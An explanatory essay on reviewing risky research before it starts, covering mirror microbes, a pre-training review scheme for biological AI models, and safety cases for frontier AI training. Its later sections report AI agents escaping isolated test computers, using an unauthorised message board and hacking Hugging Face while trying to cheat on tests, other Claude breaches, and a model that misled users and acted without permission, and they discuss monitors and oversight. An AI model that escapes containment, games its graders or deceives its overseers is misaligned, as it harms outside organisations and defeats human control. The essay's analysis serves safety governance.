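Researchers have estimated that creating a mirror microbe would cost about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The two American grants totaled less than 1% of that. Some scientists gave up a long-held ambition to create one, but nobody had to close a laboratory the size of Brookhaven.

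Low spending was not enough to produce an early warning. Almost nobody was paying for mirror life in 1992, yet the thorough assessment did not come until 2024. WHO's explanation is that nobody undertook one until building mirror life began to look possible. The bird flu experiments were also cheap compared with a collider, and scientists debated their risks only after completing them. In both the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments and the 2024 warning, some of the people planning the work took the danger seriously and were willing to stop.

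Research with a large budget can be limited early too. Space agencies agreed on an acceptable risk of contaminating Mars a decade before the expensive Viking landers reached it. But that limit also protected the scientists' search for life, whereas a limit on mirror ribosomes would stop some researchers from doing their main work.

Scientists disagree more about the kinds of mirror research that have had more investment. They largely agree about mirror bacteria, which few careers depend on, but disagree about mirror ribosomes and other mirror molecules, which universities and drug companies have worked on for years. This fits the claim that people are less willing to stop research they have already invested in. But mirror molecules are also more useful and less dangerous than mirror bacteria, so people with no stake in the research might disagree about them too.

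## Biological AI models: a proposal to review them before training

Scientists could describe a mirror bacterium, and worry about it, long before anyone could build one. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, June 2026), by five researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes a similarly early check on some AI models used in biology. Reviewers would weigh such a model's risks and benefits before anyone trains it.

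A *biological AI model* learns from biological data such as genetic sequences, protein structures or images. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. The trained model can estimate what a mutation will do or propose a protein that does not exist in nature. Evo 2, one of the largest, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

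The main danger is misuse. A model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make the virus bind better to human cells. That person would still have to build and test the virus. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. Chan and colleagues add that no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

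### Reasons to review before training

Most discussion of these models concerns how to test and safeguard them after they are trained. Hanke and colleagues argue that safeguards cost more at that stage, because developers have to alter abilities the model already has, monitor its users or restrict access to it. Once developers publish the weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the model or see how people use it. Guerra's team tested several models with published weights and found their safeguards cheap and easy to remove.

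Few developers add safeguards voluntarily. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any. The survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models, of which 3.2% have a documented safeguard. The share falls to 1.4% without the leading large language models, nearly all of which have safeguards. AI software extracted the details for most of the models. Staff checked every safeguard the software reported, but may not have noticed those it missed.

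The 1.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because most biological models pose no substantial risk. Chan and colleagues cite a more worrying figure from a detailed analysis of 57 leading tools: 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

The argument about cost applies mainly to large models. According to Epoch AI, training a biological model can take as little as about a day on one graphics processor or as much as millions of dollars' worth of computing. A laboratory with a small model could remove the sensitive data and retrain the model within days. For such a model, the decisive step is publishing the weights, so a review just before publication could still prevent misuse. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes evaluating models at this stage, when reviewers can test what a model actually does.

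An earlier review still has advantages, because the team has not yet promised anyone an open model and can budget for safety tests and secure hosting. Hanke and colleagues would also use the early review to prepare for a later one. For example, a team could agree before training to limit access to approved users if tests show that the model can predict successful variants of viruses that were not in its training data.

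### The five components

The proposed review has five parts:

1. **Trigger.** A model needs review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern", or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Such capabilities include predicting how a virus could evade immunity, and designing proteins that escape the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order.
2. **Risk review.** Reviewers ask how many of these capabilities the model is likely to have, how severe the harm could be, how many pathogens they apply to, and how openly the developers will release the model.
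3. **Benefit review.** Developers describe a near-term use in public health. Reviewers ask how much it would improve on existing methods and whether a less dangerous approach would do as well.
4. **Combination.** Reviewers combine the two results into an overall assessment, using both scores and written judgements.
5. **Proportionate measures.** Reviewers recommend precautions that match the risk.

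The risk review also considers what the model would add to existing models. If only the developers have the training data, the risk score may rise, because nobody else could easily build a similar model.

The fourth step is the least developed, since Hanke and colleagues offer no scoring scale or threshold. A combined score can also hide important differences. Suppose reviewers rate risk and benefit from 0 to 10 and subtract risk from benefit. A trivial model that scores 1 on both gets zero, and so does a model that scores 9 on both because it might cure a disease or help cause a pandemic. A separate limit on acceptable risk would distinguish them.

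The measures in the fifth step range from leaving out some training data to abandoning the project. Developers can also block certain requests or admit only verified users, but these controls work only while the model's weights are kept private. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Hanke and colleagues would advise against building a model, but only as a last resort, if it would greatly help misuse and have few benefits, and if no precaution would be adequate.

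### Biosecurity Data Levels

The second trigger depends on the *Biosecurity Data Levels*, which Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). The levels sort data by how much the data are likely to help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | Main contents | Proposed access |
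|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
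| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

Any data from levels 1 to 4 would trigger a review. The reasoning is that a model performs badly on subjects missing from its training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Other researchers later trained it on 110 harmful human viruses, and Chan and colleagues report that it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. This supports the link between data and abilities, but also shows that others can undo a developer's precaution if they can get the weights and the data.

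Training data are a more objective trigger for review than a model's expected abilities, because a developer can check whether a collection contains influenza genomes, whereas experts may disagree about what a model will learn from them. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise rules based on what results scientists can "reasonably" anticipate, yet they define their own levels by what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn these definitions into lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, the examples under each level are clearer than the definitions.

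The data trigger may also cover far more models than its supporters expect. In Epoch AI's survey, the most common source of training data was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, used by 159 of the 1,009 models with known training data (about 16%). The archive includes proteins from many viruses, so level 1, read literally, could require a review of every one of these models whose developers had not removed the viral proteins. Hanke and colleagues expect to review only a small fraction of models. They suggest a free tool for initial screening, which could quickly dismiss most of these cases. Another solution would be to start full reviews at level 2, but this would miss some models that learn dangerous abilities from sequences alone.

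In another respect, the levels are too narrow. Levels 1 to 4 list only data about viruses, so data about bacteria and toxins fall into level 0. A model trained on such data would need review only under the first trigger.

### A hypothetical model for tomato growers

Suppose a university team wants to identify the virus in a diseased tomato leaf from a fragment of its genetic code, so that growers can remove infected plants sooner. The team plans to train a model on a public collection of plant and animal virus genomes and then publish the weights.

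The model is not expected to have any capability of concern, but its training data belong to level 1. The lead researcher therefore asks for a review before applying for a grant. The reviewers rate the risk as low because the model will recognise known viruses and cannot design new ones. However, they notice that the team intends to publish the weights, and that the data include human viruses the model does not need.

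The benefit is harder to review. Hanke and colleagues ask for a use in public health, which this model lacks, so the reviewers have to count its value to agriculture instead. They also find that existing software already identifies the most common tomato viruses. They rate the benefit as modest but greater than the risk.

They recommend removing the animal viruses from the training data. This takes an afternoon and does not affect the model's usefulness to growers. The team also agrees to test the finished model for any unexpected ability to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses, and to keep the weights private if it finds one. The whole review takes three weeks. Removing the virus data after training would have meant training the model again, and after publication it would have been too late.

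For a model this harmless, three weeks is a noticeable delay for a small gain in safety. Many level 1 cases would probably be similar, so the first check would have to be quick.

### Whether developers know what a model will do

Hanke and colleagues argue that early review suits biological AI models because developers build many of them for a single purpose known from the start. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict mutations that help viruses evade the immune system. In general-purpose AI, by contrast, unintended dangerous abilities can emerge during training. Reviewers can assume that a biological model will work, even though its developers cannot be sure that it will.

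This is a good argument about intended abilities, but a model can have other uses. Chan and colleagues describe a model for drug discovery that avoided toxic molecules. Researchers reversed its goal, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic ones. A reviewer who considered only the stated purpose would probably have approved the model, as with the mousepox experiment. Asking what would happen if someone reversed the goal could have revealed the danger before training. Knowing a model's purpose is therefore useful only if reviewers also consider how someone could repurpose the model.

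A model's risk can also change after its review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may increasingly coordinate multiple biological tools. Reviewers who judged each tool separately might not have considered what an agent could do with all of them together.

Hanke and colleagues admit that their argument fits foundation models less well. Other researchers adapt these broad models, such as Evo 2, for many tasks, so their abilities are harder to anticipate. Reviewers would also have to consider how easily someone could add a dangerous ability through further training. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey is an adaptation of an earlier one, so a mistake in reviewing a foundation model could affect many others. The data trigger is most useful for these models, because it would require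 a review of any foundation model trained on human virus data, whatever its developers expected it to do.

Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's five authors, said of trends in AI's abilities that "We're constantly surprised," according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). She meant this as a reason to prepare for the worst, but it is also a reason to distrust a reassuring forecast about a single model.

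The biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected to an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, arguing that people must understand what biological models can do before governments regulate them, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). This is the Collingridge dilemma again, but here researchers can learn much from models that already exist. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend systematically comparing models trained with and without particular datasets. Reviewers could use the results to judge the next model before anyone trains it.

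### Reviewers, conflicts of interest and trials

Some developers already assess their own models. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a foundation model for viruses that its developers considered low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect people. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two models whose training data include human pathogens. Their developers thought them much safer than Evo because they analyse sequences instead of generating new ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developers were judging their own work. Under the proposal, their training data would have triggered a review in which other people checked these arguments before training.

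The proposal does not fully remove the conflict of interest. At a university, the lead researcher would still have to flag the model, and might not if a review could delay the work or lose it funding. A company's reviewers might put its commercial interests first. Funders could catch some unflagged models, but they may lack the necessary expertise. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge all these problems, and add that few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to review such models.

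They also concede that scoring would be subjective and that nobody can accurately quantify benefits and harms that may be years away. To make decisions more consistent, they suggest standard examples, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised register of past decisions. They warn that slow or inconsistent compulsory reviews could drive developers to places with weaker oversight.

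The proposal is therefore to start with voluntary reviews. If the process proves useful and practical, reviews would become compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm. Careful developers are the most likely to join a voluntary scheme, so its results might be a poor guide to how the process would work with reluctant ones.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the framework, or a direct reply to it, in the four months since it came out. Hanke and colleagues suggest testing it on historical examples. Reviewers could receive only the original plans for EVEScape, Evo 2 and the drug discovery model, and researchers could then compare the reviewers' predictions with what the models turned out to do.

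The US government has moved away from such reviews for now. Its 2024 policy recommended voluntary reviews for models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The July 2026 replacement exempts most purely computational research, although an interagency group will monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

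## General-purpose AI: training runs, tests and limits set in advance

Reviewers of a biological model can start from its intended purpose, but the models behind ChatGPT and Claude have no single purpose. Their developers first train them to predict text from a huge collection, a stage called *pretraining*. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the amount of computing, but they learn much of what the finished model can do only by testing it.

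This makes general-purpose AI the hardest case to assess in advance. Years before RHIC ran, physicists knew which nuclei it would collide and at what energy. A developer planning a new model does not know how good it will be at breaking into computers, or what it will do when a task is impossible. Earlier models are some guide, but they are least useful for predicting an ability that none of them had.

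Assessors can still examine the plan by checking whether the tasks reward cheating and by attacking the isolated computers in which the model will work to see whether anything gets out. Both checks mostly concern the model's surroundings, so assessors need only a rough idea of its abilities. The checks fail if the new model is much better at escaping than the testers were.

### Four points at which to assess a model

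| Point | What assessors know | What they have to guess | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data, the tasks, the scale, and how earlier models behaved | New abilities and habits | Everything, including whether to train |
| During training | Test results from unfinished versions, and records of what they did | How the model will change in the rest of the run | The tasks, the scoring and the isolation |
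| Before internal use | Test results from the trained model | How it behaves over long tasks with real files and tools | Who may use it, and with what supervision |
| Before release | The experience of the developer's own staff | What millions of users will do with it | The terms of release, or whether to release it at all |

Under its first safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. A run that used 16 times as much effective computing power as the last tested model would include at least four rounds of tests. By late 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal use and release, and required a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's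 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Training is part of the research stage, so the first of these reviews comes after it.

AI developers are less committed to a design than collider builders are, because they can reuse much of what they have paid for. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had been less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor, and had pushed ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI lost a product and some time, but it hoped to put the same pretrained model through more reinforcement learning and build later products from it. Cancelling the collider at Brookhaven would have meant losing the machine. The OpenAI case also shows that a review before release can work when the danger comes from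 releasing the model.

### Accidents before release

In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills, AI agents got out of their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The danger came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning that began in May. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents, although the developers had not enabled communication between them. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission.

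A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance, so the company repaired the affected service and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and within days they had got into Hugging Face's systems. An alarm at OpenAI led staff to the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. There was time between the first signs and the attack for a review to stop the tests, but a review scheduled for release would never have taken place.

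The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the expected answer but believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. It did not, so continuing the attack did not raise their scores. Before the test, an assessor could have asked what an extremely persistent agent would do with a task it could not solve, without knowing which security flaws the agents would find.

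OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. Virologists face the same problem when they have to make a virus to find out how well it spreads. But part of the risk in OpenAI's tests was unnecessary. The company later found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public product. It also concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. By then, OpenAI had used the lessons of the incident to improve its monitors, so this finding may overstate how well the system it had in July would have worked.

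In an update on 18 August, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on the largest reinforcement learning runs because it considered these the most dangerous work. It did not monitor the tests of hacking skill. Assessing the risk in advance did not help here because the assessors ranked the hazards wrongly.

Outsiders assessed the incident only after it was over. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board in that week, according to Greenblatt's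 (2026) summary of the findings. That week excluded the training in which the behaviour had first appeared and most of a later attack on OpenAI's own network.

METR has since asked for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, and a developer that starts its next training run in the meantime may train the same behaviour into another model.

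Anthropic had a similar failure. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Two companies made related mistakes within a few months, which suggests that the OpenAI case was not a freak event.

Other failures appeared in ordinary use by staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from these failures and restored limited access. Although OpenAI had tightened its controls after July, in September an agent used a gap in the internet restrictions during training to query a public chatbot.

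None of these incidents was a global accident. The reported harm was to computer systems and data, and OpenAI could end the July attack by shutting down the tests. Still, by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. An agent that depends on its developer's computers is nevertheless easier to stop than a virus that has left the laboratory. The incidents are strong evidence that a model can do harm before release, but much weaker evidence about whether that harm could become global. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

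### Thresholds and their authors

Several AI companies publish frameworks that set out in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three of these frameworks. All three companies planned to test what their models could do and listed conditions under which they would halt development if their safeguards were inadequate. They also reserved the right to revise their policies as they learned more.

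A company might set its threshold at the point where a model can help an untrained person make a known biological weapon. Such a *capability threshold* differs from an acceptable-risk limit because it describes what a model can do and leaves out the probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider a risk limit more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend choosing the acceptable risk first, using it to work out the capability threshold, and then relying mainly on that threshold for decisions.

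As an invented example, suppose that ten groups a year try to make a weapon and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. If society will accept an added yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000, a model may raise each group's chance by no more than a tenth of its original value. Developers could test for that by giving the model to some volunteers and not to others, and comparing how well they do on harmless versions of the task. However, the limit depends on a guess about how many groups are trying. If there are 100 instead of ten, the model may raise each group's chance by no more than a hundredth.

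OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition sets no limit on how probable such harm may be.

Thresholds set in advance have nevertheless changed what companies do. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its Astra models might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, which the company had defined before Astra existed. OpenAI paused internal work on the models, before any customer could use them, until it met stricter security requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. The July attack, however, depended on agents' inclinations as well as their skill. thezvi quotes OpenAI as wanting "a broader approach" that goes beyond its existing framework.

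A company can also drop limits it set in advance. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it revised its policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its reason was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence over how the technology develops.

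That argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company may only change which company builds the dangerous model first. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, so it could have made the pledge conditional from the beginning. The argument also depends on Anthropic handling a dangerous model better than its rivals would, and the company is not a neutral judge of that.

A limit still has some value even if whoever set it can change it. Anthropic made its pledge in public, so outsiders could see the change and criticise it, whereas the public learned of Compton's limit only 14 years after the bomb test. Employees can also appeal to a written rule when they disagree with a manager. Such a limit fails mainly when obeying it becomes expensive, which is when people most need it. It would bind a company more firmly if someone else had to approve any change, or if any weakening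 took effect only after a long delay.

Companies sometimes stop without such a pledge. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both companies chose when to stop and for how long, whereas a binding limit would apply even if a company wanted to continue.

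By December 2026 OpenAI was proposing limits that all developers would share. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested capping how far AI may exceed human abilities and raising the cap as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. Shared limits would address Anthropic's complaint about competition, but Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce them.

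They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the model's perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive for an early limit because developers can measure it during pretraining, long before they test a model's ability to hack. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code. Two models with the same perplexity could also behave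 very differently after reinforcement learning, so a perplexity limit would need to be combined with the other tests OpenAI wants to use.

### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally these would become *safety cases*, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be hard.

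Most safety cases concern whether to deploy a finished system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended them to development, including design and training. OpenAI's proposal also moves toward covering development, and the July attack is the obvious reason.

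卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describe what the documents would contain. The argument has three technical parts:

1. **Training.** People and AI agents review the tasks and repair any that reward cheating. Developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further work. The automated graders never see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
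2. **Containment.** Staff repeatedly attack the isolated computers and the infrastructure around them, using versions of the model taken from the run itself. They store records of what the agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
3. **Monitoring.** An automatic system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour and alerts someone on call. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run pauses by itself.

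Someone else then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer that report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a newly found security flaw undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that argument.

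Such an assessment comes after the run is designed but before it starts. Reviewers can still remove a badly chosen task or strengthen the isolation, and the company loses little by waiting. But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so the company would already have paid for pretraining.

The risk of a run is the product of the three parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 2 chance that agents try to break out, a 1 in 100 chance that the isolation fails if they do, and a 1 in 20 chance that the monitors then fail to notice in time. The risk is then 1 in 4,000 per run. That figure may be too low, because it treats the failures as independent, and a model clever enough to defeat the isolation may also be better than most at avoiding notice. If the monitors would miss half of such escapes, the risk is 1 in 400 per run, or about 5% over 20 runs. Fouchier's estimate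 for his laboratory had the same weakness. The July attack began in tests that had weak isolation and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning, so neither protection could make up for the other.

The dissenting report is the most promising feature, since Ord and colleagues recommended something similar for colliders. But its author works for the company, and so does everyone with a veto. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and some technical staff, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management. He also wants an agent's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That would be useful, because attempts are much more common than successful escapes and would provide evidence before anything got out.

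In 卜's account, the leaders have no agreed figure for how much risk is too much. Two of them could agree with everything in the same safety case and still vote differently. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that it meets standards a regulator has set.

Companies might also not write honest safety cases when the answer was inconvenient. An earlier essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, pointed out that their commitments were vague and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had clearly promised cases of a high standard. OpenAI has since proposed more than the essay expected. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's product launches, left the company and argued in October that the main problem was its culture. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A safety case written in a hurry would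 have the same problem. Robinson wanted AI laboratories to have overlapping safeguards like those of nuclear plants and airports.

Outside assessors could help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers, and that monitors would detect reasoning about doing so. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from the reports. Apollo also cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's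 promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, outsiders will be involved before an accident, which was not the case in July.

### Tegmark's Compton-style calculation

In sketches of safety cases, Anthropic researchers wrote that these arguments should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. They thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

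In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had helped repair the safety argument for colliders, urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before building one, as Compton's colleagues had reportedly calculated the risk before the first atomic test. He called this chance the "Compton constant" and estimated it at about 90%.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tries to estimate how often a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one that tries to evade it. The paper treats oversight as a contest and gives both sides ratings like those of chess players. It then considers a chain in which each trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one. When the final system is rated 400 points above the first supervisor, the chain succeeds between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on which of four games represents the contest.

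The main difficulty is that nobody knows which game, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligence, and the estimates differ more than fivefold between games. The researchers also had to extrapolate from present models to much stronger ones. The physicists of 1945 could calculate whether a fire in the air would spread, but no comparable theory predicts an AI system's goals or actions. Compton's figure is also a poor precedent, since Bethe said Compton had made it up.

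Experts can still estimate the risk without a model of it, but others have no way to check the estimate. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI smarter than people would cause human extinction. The News International points out that such predictions are impossible to test. A company that wanted to continue could find another expert whose estimate is much lower.

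Tegmark's proposal is more useful for making companies write down their risk calculations than for getting the right answer. A company that had to publish its calculation would have to list its assumptions, and critics could challenge each one. If the company could not defend any bound on the risk, that would be worth knowing before training, although it would not show whether the risk was high or low. Governments would still have to decide what to do about a project whose risk nobody can calculate.

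### What the law requires, and when

In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it meets the two main sets of rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

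| Point | EU code of practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | The company notifies the European Commission once it knows that the model will be large enough to count as a systemic risk, and writes a safety framework | A large developer must already have published a safety framework |
| Internal use | The company assesses risks throughout the model's life, and continues development only if it judges them acceptable | The developer regularly sends the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
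| Release | The company gives regulators a safety report before putting the model on the market | The developer publishes a report before release or at the same time |
| After an incident | The company reports serious incidents, within days for the worst | The developer reports critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The EU's rules apply earlier. A company plans its computing in advance, so it often knows before training ends that a model will pass the size threshold. The code also requires the company to define levels of risk and decide beforehand which it will accept. But the company chooses the levels itself, so the code doesn't determine how strict the limit is.

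California's law mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. Companies do not need the state's approval for a training run, and they can release a model on the day they publish the required report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

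Neither set of rules requires a regulator's consent before training. Both also deal less with models that stay inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers models that the company has released, and internal ones only in some cases, when they might get around human oversight. The model behind most of the July attack was internal and still at the research stage. OpenAI points out that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires, but it can change those practices without asking anyone.

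The AI Security Institute is working on technical standards with developers and does not want to impose them. An American proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further. It argues that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and specify the safeguards for each level. Government examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They could check safeguards during training, but they would still need a way to assign a hazard level to a model still in training.
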